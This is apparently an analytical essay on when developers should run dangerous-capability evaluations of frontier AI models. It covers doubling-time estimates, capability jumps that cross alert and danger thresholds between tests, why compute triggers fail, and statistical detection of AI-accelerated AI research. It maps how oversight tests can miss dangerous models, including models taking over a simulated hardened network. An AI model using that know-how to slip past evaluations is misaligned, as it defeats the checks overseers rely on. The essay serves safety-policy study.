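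Testing each version suits release decisions because it keeps customers from getting a model that nobody has assessed. But it doesn't limit how much capability can grow between versions, or how long employees can use a model before its release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company was using internally on a limited scale. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Running the same tests more often would probably not have helped, because the tests were at fault as well as the schedule.

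The best schedule is probably to run a full round of tests after a set time, after a set increase in effective compute, or before a new kind of use, whichever comes first. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers shorten the gaps by running light tests throughout training, including general benchmarks and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and starting a fuller assessment if the results depart sharply from the usual pattern. In the worked example, if this monitoring cut the wait from six months to one, the developer would need 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 months, and an alert at a quarter would be early enough even with four-month doublings. This works only if scores on the light tests change as the dangerous capability grows, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how benchmark gains translate into real-world abilities.

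### How long testers need, and how long they get

The worked example allows a month for evaluation, which is realistic for some tests but not all. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum estimated that developers could compare a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks within days. Tests for a particular skill that attackers lack took from a few days to a couple of weeks for models close to a threshold, and longer if the first results were unclear. Simulations of a whole attack with human participants need so many resources that the Forum doubts whether developers can run them for every model. It suggests running them periodically to estimate the overall risk and applying the results to similar models.

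A developer can save time by starting on the safeguards before the evaluation is finished. Evaluation and response then overlap, so the longer of the two replaces E + R in the timing condition. This saves a month in the worked example. The Forum mentions a stronger form of this, in which developers release a model on a limited scale, with safeguards designed for the worst plausible result, while detailed testing continues. The drawback is that some of these safeguards will prove unnecessary.

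Outside testers often get less time than the Forum's estimates allow for. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 were enough to test particular skills and do some follow-up, but the UK AI Security Institute's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 were only about as long as the Forum allows for automated comparisons. These are only two cases, and a team that has already tested the previous model can reuse much of its work. But three days leave very little time to find out why a model failed a task and try again with better tools. Dario Amodei has proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. A wait that long would give testers time for this work if they had access throughout.

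A shorter testing period makes E smaller in the timing condition, but if the tests miss a dangerous model, the developer loses a full interval. Extending outside testing from three working days to three weeks adds a little over half a month. With six months between rounds, the extra time is worthwhile on timing alone if it lowers the chance of a miss by about ten percentage points.

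## What happens to a fixed rule when progress speeds up or jumps

The timing condition uses a single doubling time, T, for all future progress. It therefore assumes stationarity, meaning that progress will continue as it has so far. Specifically, it assumes that capability grows at a constant rate, at the same rate in every field, and smoothly between one test and the next. The evidence against each assumption is different, and so is the damage to the rule if that assumption is false.

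### Is the growth rate constant?

METR's time horizons are the longest record of AI progress on a single scale. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and usually takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model six independent runs at every task and fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The number a is higher for abler models, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. The 50% is an average over tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results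 on the rest.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 210 days for the long-run trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. With its enlarged task set of January 2026, METR estimated a little over four months for the period since 2023. METR updated its figures again on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about one working week.

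If a working week is 40 hours, it is three doublings above the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At seven months per doubling, models' time horizons would have reached that length in August 2027.

Even people who follow these figures closely were surprised. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The old trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already seemed "much too conservative".

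Errors in the human times probably don't explain the acceleration. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate could be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that. The recent part of the trend is also the least certain. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most of the times in the November set were also estimates. METR acknowledges in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that measurement has become harder as models have improved.

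A second dataset shows a much sharper trend break, meaning a date at which the rate of progress changes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. The model only proposes experiments, and a fixed coding agent runs them on a single GPU for up to 40 hours of computing. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks became the baseline. If the expert needed 20 GPU hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

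Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 times the expert baseline. But the models' final scores, not adjusted for how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The difference probably arises because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a small gain in score corresponds to a large saving in time.

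| Measure | Doubling time | Lead time from an alert at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 14 months |
| METR horizon, since 2023 | about 4 months | about 8 months |
| METR horizon, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| TasteVal compute, to December 2025 | 14 months | 28 months |
| TasteVal compute, since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 6 months |
| TasteVal final score | 14.6 months | 29 months |

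The developer in the earlier example needs 12 months: up to 6 until the next test, 1 to evaluate the model and 5 to get the safeguards working. In December 2025, it could have expected 28 months of warning based on two years of TasteVal compute multipliers, but it would have got about 6. Even the slow end of the interval gives only 10 months. If it had used final scores instead of compute multipliers, it would not have noticed anything wrong.

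The compute multiplier seems the better of the two for the danger that AI will speed up AI research, because OpenAI defines its Critical level for self-improvement by the speed of progress. The estimate since the break is still shaky because it depends on eight tasks and less than a year of releases. Jaffe and Sherburn also made the tasks easy to verify, with quick feedback, so the estimate may exaggerate progress on real research.

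There is also reason to expect the rate to keep changing. METR examined how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

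If better models shorten the next doubling, a large margin gives less warning than it appears to. Suppose the first doubling after an alert takes 4 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Two doublings then take 7.2 months instead of 8, a small difference. Four doublings take 11.8 months instead of 16, so a developer that set its alert at a sixteenth of the danger level would lose more than four months of the warning it had planned on.

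### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. An S-curve starts out looking exponential, is steepest at half its final height (the inflection), and then levels off. In their fit, the inflection came on 6 June 2025, and the curve matched the data far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

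Later models have gone well past that curve. METR measured horizons of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The inflection lies between those dates, so the curve should level off at roughly four hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval whose lower bound was 5.3 hours.

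Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate forecast, in which an AI model's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The forecast stays close to METR's old trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives just under 7 hours at that date. A few months later, Astra's horizon was around a working week, which exceeded both the forecast plateau and the exponential trend it was meant to replace.

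The S-curve fitted so well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the fit. A 50% error is 2 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon but 60 minutes for one with a 2-hour horizon, and the second error counts 900 times as much once squared. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which treats the two errors equally. METR also rejects S-curves because the left half of one looks like an exponential, and when only that half has been observed, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of errors isn't fair, and they present the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

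Their explanation of the source of growth is more useful than the fit. They prove that if capability is the product of several technologies whose S-curves are evenly spaced, growth is exponential at first and slows as the technologies mature one by one. With three technologies, the growth rate is roughly 3, then 2, then 1, and finally zero. In this model the rate can rise only if a new technology arrives, as trained reasoning did with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. A constant rate over many years would therefore be something of a coincidence, and a developer that has just shortened its T to 3.6 months could find in a year that this is too short. Its safeguards would then be ready before they are needed, which is better than having them late when the potential harms are severe.

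Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the time-horizon scale but do not dispute the exponential growth. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

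This affects a margin expressed in doublings. If the alert were at 5 minutes and the danger threshold at 20, a small improvement could take a model past both. Nobody would set thresholds that low, but METR's tasks in this dataset stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. With a danger threshold of 300 hours, as in an earlier example, the two doublings below it might take a year, or the next release might achieve both with little improvement.

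### Does every field advance at the same rate?

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Giving each field its own threshold handles the different levels, but if growth rates also differ, each field needs its own T as well.

Reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, gives a reason to expect jumps in progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

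METR's November update included several tasks of the second sort. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But there are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time.

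Different models can lead in different fields, even when answers in those fields are easy to check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down by field the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Astra has the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A developer that starts its full tests only when an overall index rises could therefore overlook a model that has moved ahead in a single dangerous field.

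The widest gap is between benchmarks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates of models' time horizons with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google employees give their own models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI, which was about 16 minutes, and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, which was about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would imply.

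Part of this difference is expected. An employee's request depends on colleagues, old code and unstated preferences, while a METR task is self-contained, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's index. Still, the comparison is a good argument against using METR's doubling time for every threshold. Writing a working exploit resembles METR's tasks, since a program can check the result in seconds. Growing a pathogen in a laboratory is slow and messy, and nobody can train a model on millions of attempts at it. A developer that uses METR's 3.6-month doubling time for both will probably be about right for cybersecurity but too pessimistic for the laboratory part of biology. Using the slow growth rate for everyday work instead will make its cyber alert come far too late.

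### Is progress smooth between tests?

Progress on software in general was fairly smooth in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would produce 8-hour horizons by that August. Instead, the trend was moderately faster, without any very large jumps, even though companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

Progress in cybersecurity was less smooth that autumn. The best score on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August to 76% by November. Some of that rise could be ordinary growth, because percentages change fastest in the middle of the scale. The odds of success rose 8.6 times, from 0.37 to 3.2. If the odds halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, that rise is equivalent to about three doublings of the horizon in three months. Steady four-month doublings would have raised the score only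 to about 38%.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope. If the odds of success fall by a factor of eight with each doubling in task length, the same rise in score corresponds to only one doubling, which would still be slightly faster than the trend. If a developer reports scores without the difficulty of the tasks, readers cannot tell a jump from a steep part of the curve.

The UK AI Security Institute recorded a more abrupt change in 2026. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before its release in June, never managed it. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start,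 so the result overstates what they could do against a guarded company. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The first report of a model beating the institute's small, weakly defended network had come only in April.

A model can go from never succeeding at an attack to always succeeding without any sudden change inside it. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each with probability q, so the whole attack succeeds with probability q²⁰. That is about 1% when q is 0.80, 36% when q is 0.95, and 82% when q is 0.99. A developer that tested single steps would see q rise gradually, while one that tested only complete attacks would see no successes for a long time and then a leap. This is a strong argument for giving partial credit, as ExploitBench does. The leap in danger is still real, because only a complete attack harms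 a victim.

Tests are sometimes too imprecise to show whether progress has jumped. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours, up from just under 5. That is a gain of 1.3 doublings, when the normal gain over that period, at four months per doubling, would have been 0.6. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to nearly four doublings. Anthropic would have had a newer model by the time further tests could have narrowed that range.

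### Crossing two thresholds at once

A jump is most dangerous when it takes a model past the alert threshold and the danger threshold between two rounds of tests. Let m be the margin between them in doublings, log₂(D/A), and let G be the growth in capability from one round to the next, also in doublings. If G is no larger than m, accurate tests will always find a model at or above the alert level before they find a dangerous one. If G is larger, the first model to set off the alert may already be dangerous. When the model in the previous round is equally likely to be anywhere in the G doublings below the alert, the chance of this is

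1 − m / G.

With four-month doublings and a test every six months, steady growth makes G equal to 1.5. If one release in that interval adds an extra 1.3 doublings, about the best estimate for Opus 4.6's whole gain, G rises to 2.8. If it adds 3 doublings, as the capture-the-flag result might suggest, G rises to 4.5.

| Growth between rounds | Alert at a quarter (m = 2) | Alert at an eighth (m = 3) |
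|---|---|---|
| 1.5 doublings, no jump | 0% | 0% |
| 2.8 doublings | 29% | 0% |
| 4.5 doublings | 56% | 33% |

These are the chances that the alert gives no lead time. In that case, the developer in the example would have a dangerous model when the evaluation ended and would still need its full response time, the last 5 of the 12 months, to get safeguards working. It could avoid the risk only by holding the model back until the safeguards worked. A jump that stops short of the danger threshold still uses up part of the margin.

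Testing more often helps less when progress jumps than when it is steady. With monthly rounds, steady growth adds only a quarter of a doubling between tests, but a release that adds 3 doublings still brings G to 3.25. If the alert threshold is a quarter of the upper one, the chance of crossing both at once is then 38%. The developer has to either test the model during training, so that one large jump becomes several smaller ones, or widen the margin. A sensible minimum margin is the largest gain the developer has seen between two rounds in that field. The next gain may be larger, but this is still a better basis for the margin than an average growth rate, which doesn't show jumps.

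### Why compute stopped working as a clock

The early frameworks scheduled tests by compute partly to avoid such surprises. This worked reasonably well while most compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because capability rose fairly regularly as pretraining compute increased.

Reinforcement learning broke the connection between total training compute and capability because it began as a tiny part of that compute. Suppose it accounts for 1% of a model's training compute and the developer increases it tenfold. The model may become far better at hacking, but total compute rises by only 9%. Under a rule that requires tests after every fourfold increase in total compute, the developer could multiply its reinforcement learning compute by 300 before it had to run any tests.

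If reinforcement learning already accounts for half of total compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5, which does trigger the tests. The compute trigger was therefore least reliable when reinforcement learning was small and growing quickly, and it should become somewhat more reliable as reinforcement learning takes a larger share. The same arithmetic gives some support to Ge and colleagues, since a company can't keep increasing reinforcement learning tenfold once it uses half the company's computers.

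Longer reasoning is a bigger problem for the clock, because it requires no additional training. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the higher token limit alone increased the length of tasks that the best models could reliably complete from 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. An alert set at a quarter of the danger level leaves a margin of only two doublings. Customers can make the same change after release by paying for more tokens, without affecting the developer's record of training compute.

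Effective compute was meant to account for better methods. But to include reinforcement learning, a developer has to estimate how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement, which requires testing the model. The developer therefore has to test the model's capabilities just to decide when its capability evaluations are due. It can use quick automated tests for this, but not before training starts.

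Perplexity has a related weakness. OpenAI's perplexity data show a recent trend break that does not appear in two broader capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that the difference arises because models vary in how much they gain from producing more tokens. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the indices are right, a developer that scheduled its tests by perplexity would recently have tested more often than it needed to. That costs money, but it is a much safer mistake than the one that scheduling by compute led to when reinforcement learning was new.

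## Using a change in the rate of progress as the trigger

Faster progress shortens the warning a developer gets from every threshold. It can also be a danger in itself, because AI that does AI research could build better AI, which would then do the research even faster. Anthropic has therefore made a speed-up in progress one of its thresholds. To apply it, the company has to notice a speed-up soon after it begins and then work out whether AI caused it.

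### The doubling threshold

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second case, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a large part of the cause, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

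To meet the threshold, progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose other causes would by now have halved the pace of progress, but AI has restored it. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic added this case to its changelog in July 2026, arguing that progress should continue at a steady rate if the slowdown keeps cancelling out AI's contribution. But the two may not keep cancelling out. If delays in opening data centres had caused the slowdown, for example, progress could jump as soon as they opened.

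The trigger refers to the rate of progress in capabilities, not the rate of researchers' output. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that the wording allowed either meaning.

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically lead to a pause. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also plans to have completed several safeguards by the time the threshold is crossed, including ambitious security research and AI analysis of the logs of all critical development work.

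The August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls a doubling of the rate of progress a "potential early warning". The company is most worried about effective compute growing by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in one year. In its example, effective compute normally grows by a factor of nine in a year, so a doubling means a factor of 81, or two years of normal progress in one. A factor of a thousand is about 3.1 years of normal progress, and ten billion is about 10.5. The bottom of the range is therefore not far above the alert, and growth could reach it before a slow detection method registers the doubling.

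### Putting all models on one scale

Before anyone can measure a rate of progress, they need a scale that stays useful for years. A single benchmark doesn't, because models soon reach the top of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave every model a capability c, and every benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, and assumed that

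score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (c − b))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 3, GPT-4 (estimated capability 1.60) would score 18% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 84%.

A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match 1,324 real scores from 179 models. Two models can be compared without scores on the same benchmark if other models connect them. For example, GPT-4 might share one benchmark with a later model, which shares a harder one with GPT-5. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

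The fit uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume a steady trend. When Ho and colleagues plotted the results against time, the leading models had improved by about 0.55 units a year. To look for a speed-up, they fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and estimated its date as part of the fit. They counted a doubling as detected if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

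### Simulated speed-ups and a real one

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew when progress had changed. In a typical setup, developers released 600 models over ten years, and each model had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

Noise made the biggest difference. When it rose from half to four times the baseline level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. After a speed-up, scores move further from the old trend every month, so each new model provides stronger evidence than the last. The total evidence grows with the cube of time and shrinks with the square of the noise. Detection therefore takes 8^(2/3), or 4, times as long when the noise is eight times as high.

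By the same calculation, a fourfold speed-up should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, but in the simulations it was only slightly quicker, so the method probably makes poor use of strong evidence. Ho and colleagues call it "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest looking for a better method in the statistics of sequential testing.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on data with no speed-up, and it reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. If there is a 10% chance that the rate of progress has doubled, and the method never misses a doubling, then at the average false alarm rate only about 23% of its alarms would be real. They recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation, which seems right.

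The two-to-three-month figure is also optimistic. At 600 models in ten years, or five a month, the method had 10 to 15 new models to work with in that time, nearly all close to the trend line. Epoch AI's real dataset grows at a similar rate, but many of its models are small or cheap and provide little evidence about the frontier.

In the real data, the method found a breakpoint in April 2024. Leading models improved by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the threshold for a doubling. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. They don't report an uncertainty interval for either ratio, but the method is so prone to false positives that the difference between 1.95 and 2 means very little.

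Ho and colleagues also found this break in hindsight, with data from well after April 2024. Someone who had extended the trend in September 2024, five months after the break, would still have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date as a worst case because it came just before the first reasoning models. A developer relying on the trend could have made the same underestimate.

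### How Anthropic applied the test in 2026

Anthropic adopted a version of this method in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's older tests were research tasks that a model would probably have to master before it could speed up research much. They were useful only while models failed them, and recent models had passed almost all of them.

Anthropic's own index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company kept only the models that had advanced its own frontier, split their trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and compared the slopes before and after each split. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint, so not every breakpoint shows a doubling.

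A wide range is unsurprising with so few models in the trend. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Anthropic says that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the result. It concluded that progress had sped up, that AI hadn't caused the speedup, and that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

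Anthropic reached the same conclusion about later models. Mythos 5, released in June, had the company's highest score on the index so far, but jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the score was on the long-run trend line. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 hadn't crossed the threshold. By August, the company was reporting signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Webull reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

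The index can miss gains that matter for research. Model 2, an internal model in the August report, scored only 1.5 points higher than its predecessors, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But when Anthropic tested whether models could find the root cause of problems its staff had solved, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score around 85%. If a company builds a model specifically for research, a general index may therefore change little just before research speeds up.

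### How soon anyone could know

Anthropic checks its trend again with each leading model, so even a small chance of a false alarm at each check adds up. Between November 2025 and September 2026, it released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 1 September 2026), or about one model every 2.3 months. At 0.55 units a year, the normal gain between two of these releases would be 0.105 units. If each score has a random error of 0.05 units, a typical value in Ho and colleagues' simulations, the measured gain will be at least twice the normal one about 7% of the time even if the rate of progress hasn't changed. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 50%.

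Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, originally to help factories detect when a production process had gone wrong. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To apply it here, an evaluator would measure each release's gain as a multiple of the normal gain. Suppose gains average 1 before a speed-up and 2 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. After each release, the evaluator adds the gain minus 1.5 to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Before the speed-up, the amount added averages -0.5, so the total stays near zero. Afterwards it averages 0.5, so the total tends to rise, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches a set limit.

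A single lucky model therefore rarely sets off the alarm, but several good ones in a row do. Let G be the average number of releases before a false alarm. A limit of ln(G) guarantees at least that many. The average delay in detecting a real change is then about

ln(G) / D,

where D is the information per observation, meaning the average amount by which one release raises the total after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. Here δ is 1, so D is 0.5. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when G is large, no method with the same rate of false alarms can have a shorter worst-case delay than this.

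If G is 100, the delay is 4.6 / 0.5, or about 9 releases, and if G is 1,000, it is about 14. The formula is an approximation that overstates the delay when G is this small. A limit of ln(100) actually gives an average run of about 630 releases before a false alarm, so the developer can lower the limit and detect the change sooner. The last column of the table accounts for this.

| Average run before a false alarm | Delay by the formula | Closer estimate of the delay |
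|---|---|---|
| 12 releases (2.3 years) | 5 releases, 11 months | 3 releases, 6 months |
| 100 releases (19 years) | 9 releases, 21 months | 6 releases, 14 months |
| 1,000 releases (190 years) | 14 releases, 32 months | 10 or 11 releases, 24 months |

A company that would tolerate only one false alarm in 19 years would need more than a year to detect a doubling in the rate of progress. By then, its models would have made more than two years of progress at the old rate, so the alarm would come too late to be an early warning. But the cost rule justifies a more sensitive alarm when the response is as minor as starting an investigation, and one false alarm about every two years then seems acceptable. That shortens the delay to 6 to 11 months, which is still longer than the gap between most of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

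The delay depends heavily on the noise, because D grows with the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. With the random error of 0.05 units from the simulations, a doubling would be a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, and the formula gives a delay of 4 releases instead of 9 when G is 100. If the shift were half a standard deviation, the delay would be 37 releases, or about seven years. A developer can therefore gain more from harder benchmarks that measure its best models precisely than from a better statistical method.

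More data would also help, and a developer could get it from competitors' models, its own internal models and checkpoints from training runs. These scores would share many of the same errors, though, so doubling their number would less than double the information. A real speed-up might also make releases more frequent, which would shorten the delay in months.

Any statistical method needs results from some models from after the change in the rate of progress before it can detect that change. Anthropic's threshold allows for this delay in principle, since it covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. To expect a doubling, the company would need other evidence, such as how much of the research AI is already doing.

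### Double what?

An earlier version of this threshold, in Anthropic's policy of February 2026, used a fixed baseline: a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. The current baseline depends instead on when AI's contribution became significant, which greatly affects the speed required.

The table below uses four possible baselines from Ho and colleagues and gives the doubling time of METR's time horizon that would correspond to twice each rate. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the time horizon fairly well, and each additional unit corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long.

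| Baseline | Units per year | Twice that rate | Equivalent horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to April 2024 | 0.352 | 0.70 | 3.2 months |
| All data, including before 2023 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 2.7 months |
| All data since 2023 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 2.0 months |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 1.38 | 1.6 months |

The most recent estimate of the horizon's doubling time is 3.6 months. Measured against the slowest baseline, progress is already close to the threshold, but against the fastest it would still have to more than double in speed. The conversion is rough because Ho and colleagues fitted it to models released by 2025, but the choice of baseline still matters more than most errors in measuring the current rate.

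Anthropic's rule calls for the fastest extended rate without much help from AI, which points to the period from April 2024 until AI began to contribute significantly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a few percent of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The number of lines each engineer merged per day was constant from 2021 to 2024 and then started to rise. That suggests a baseline ending around the end of 2024, less than a year after the break. Whether those months include three generations of models depends on what counts as a generation, which the policy doesn't define.

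One important advantage of the rule is that its baseline ends when AI's help becomes significant. If the baseline moved forward every year, progress could become 50% faster each year without ever reaching double the previous year's rate. Anthropic could make the rule much easier to check by publishing the dates and the rate it uses, before the next leading model comes out.

Refitting the trend line to newer models can also hide a change in the rate of progress. Mythos Preview was above the trend in April, and Mythos 5 scored higher two months later, yet the June summary put Mythos 5 on the long-run line. According to thezvi, the August report showed Mythos several months ahead of the line extended from earlier models. Both results can be true if the June line included Mythos Preview, since that would have made it steeper.

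### Was it AI?

A hiring spree, a new data centre or one clever idea could trigger a threshold that depended only on the pace of progress. That pace nearly doubled in 2024, when Anthropic's engineers still wrote almost all of the company's code. Ho and colleagues think the likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, although the acceleration in their data starts a few months before those models appeared.

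In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argued that if overall progress hasn't sped up, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't speeding it up. This is true only if nothing else is slowing progress down. The July 2026 changelog entry describes that exception, in which AI makes a large difference but the overall rate of progress stays the same.

When the trend turned upward, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace. It considered interviews the most direct evidence. The people behind the advances it could identify said that the models of the time hadn't helped them significantly. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic kept the details secret, although it shared more of them with external reviewers.

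Its next reason was that measured progress up to Mythos Preview reflects any help from earlier models and can't show how much Mythos Preview will help develop its successors. That is correct but not reassuring, because if weaker models had caused the upturn, the feedback loop would already have started, and a stronger model would probably strengthen it.

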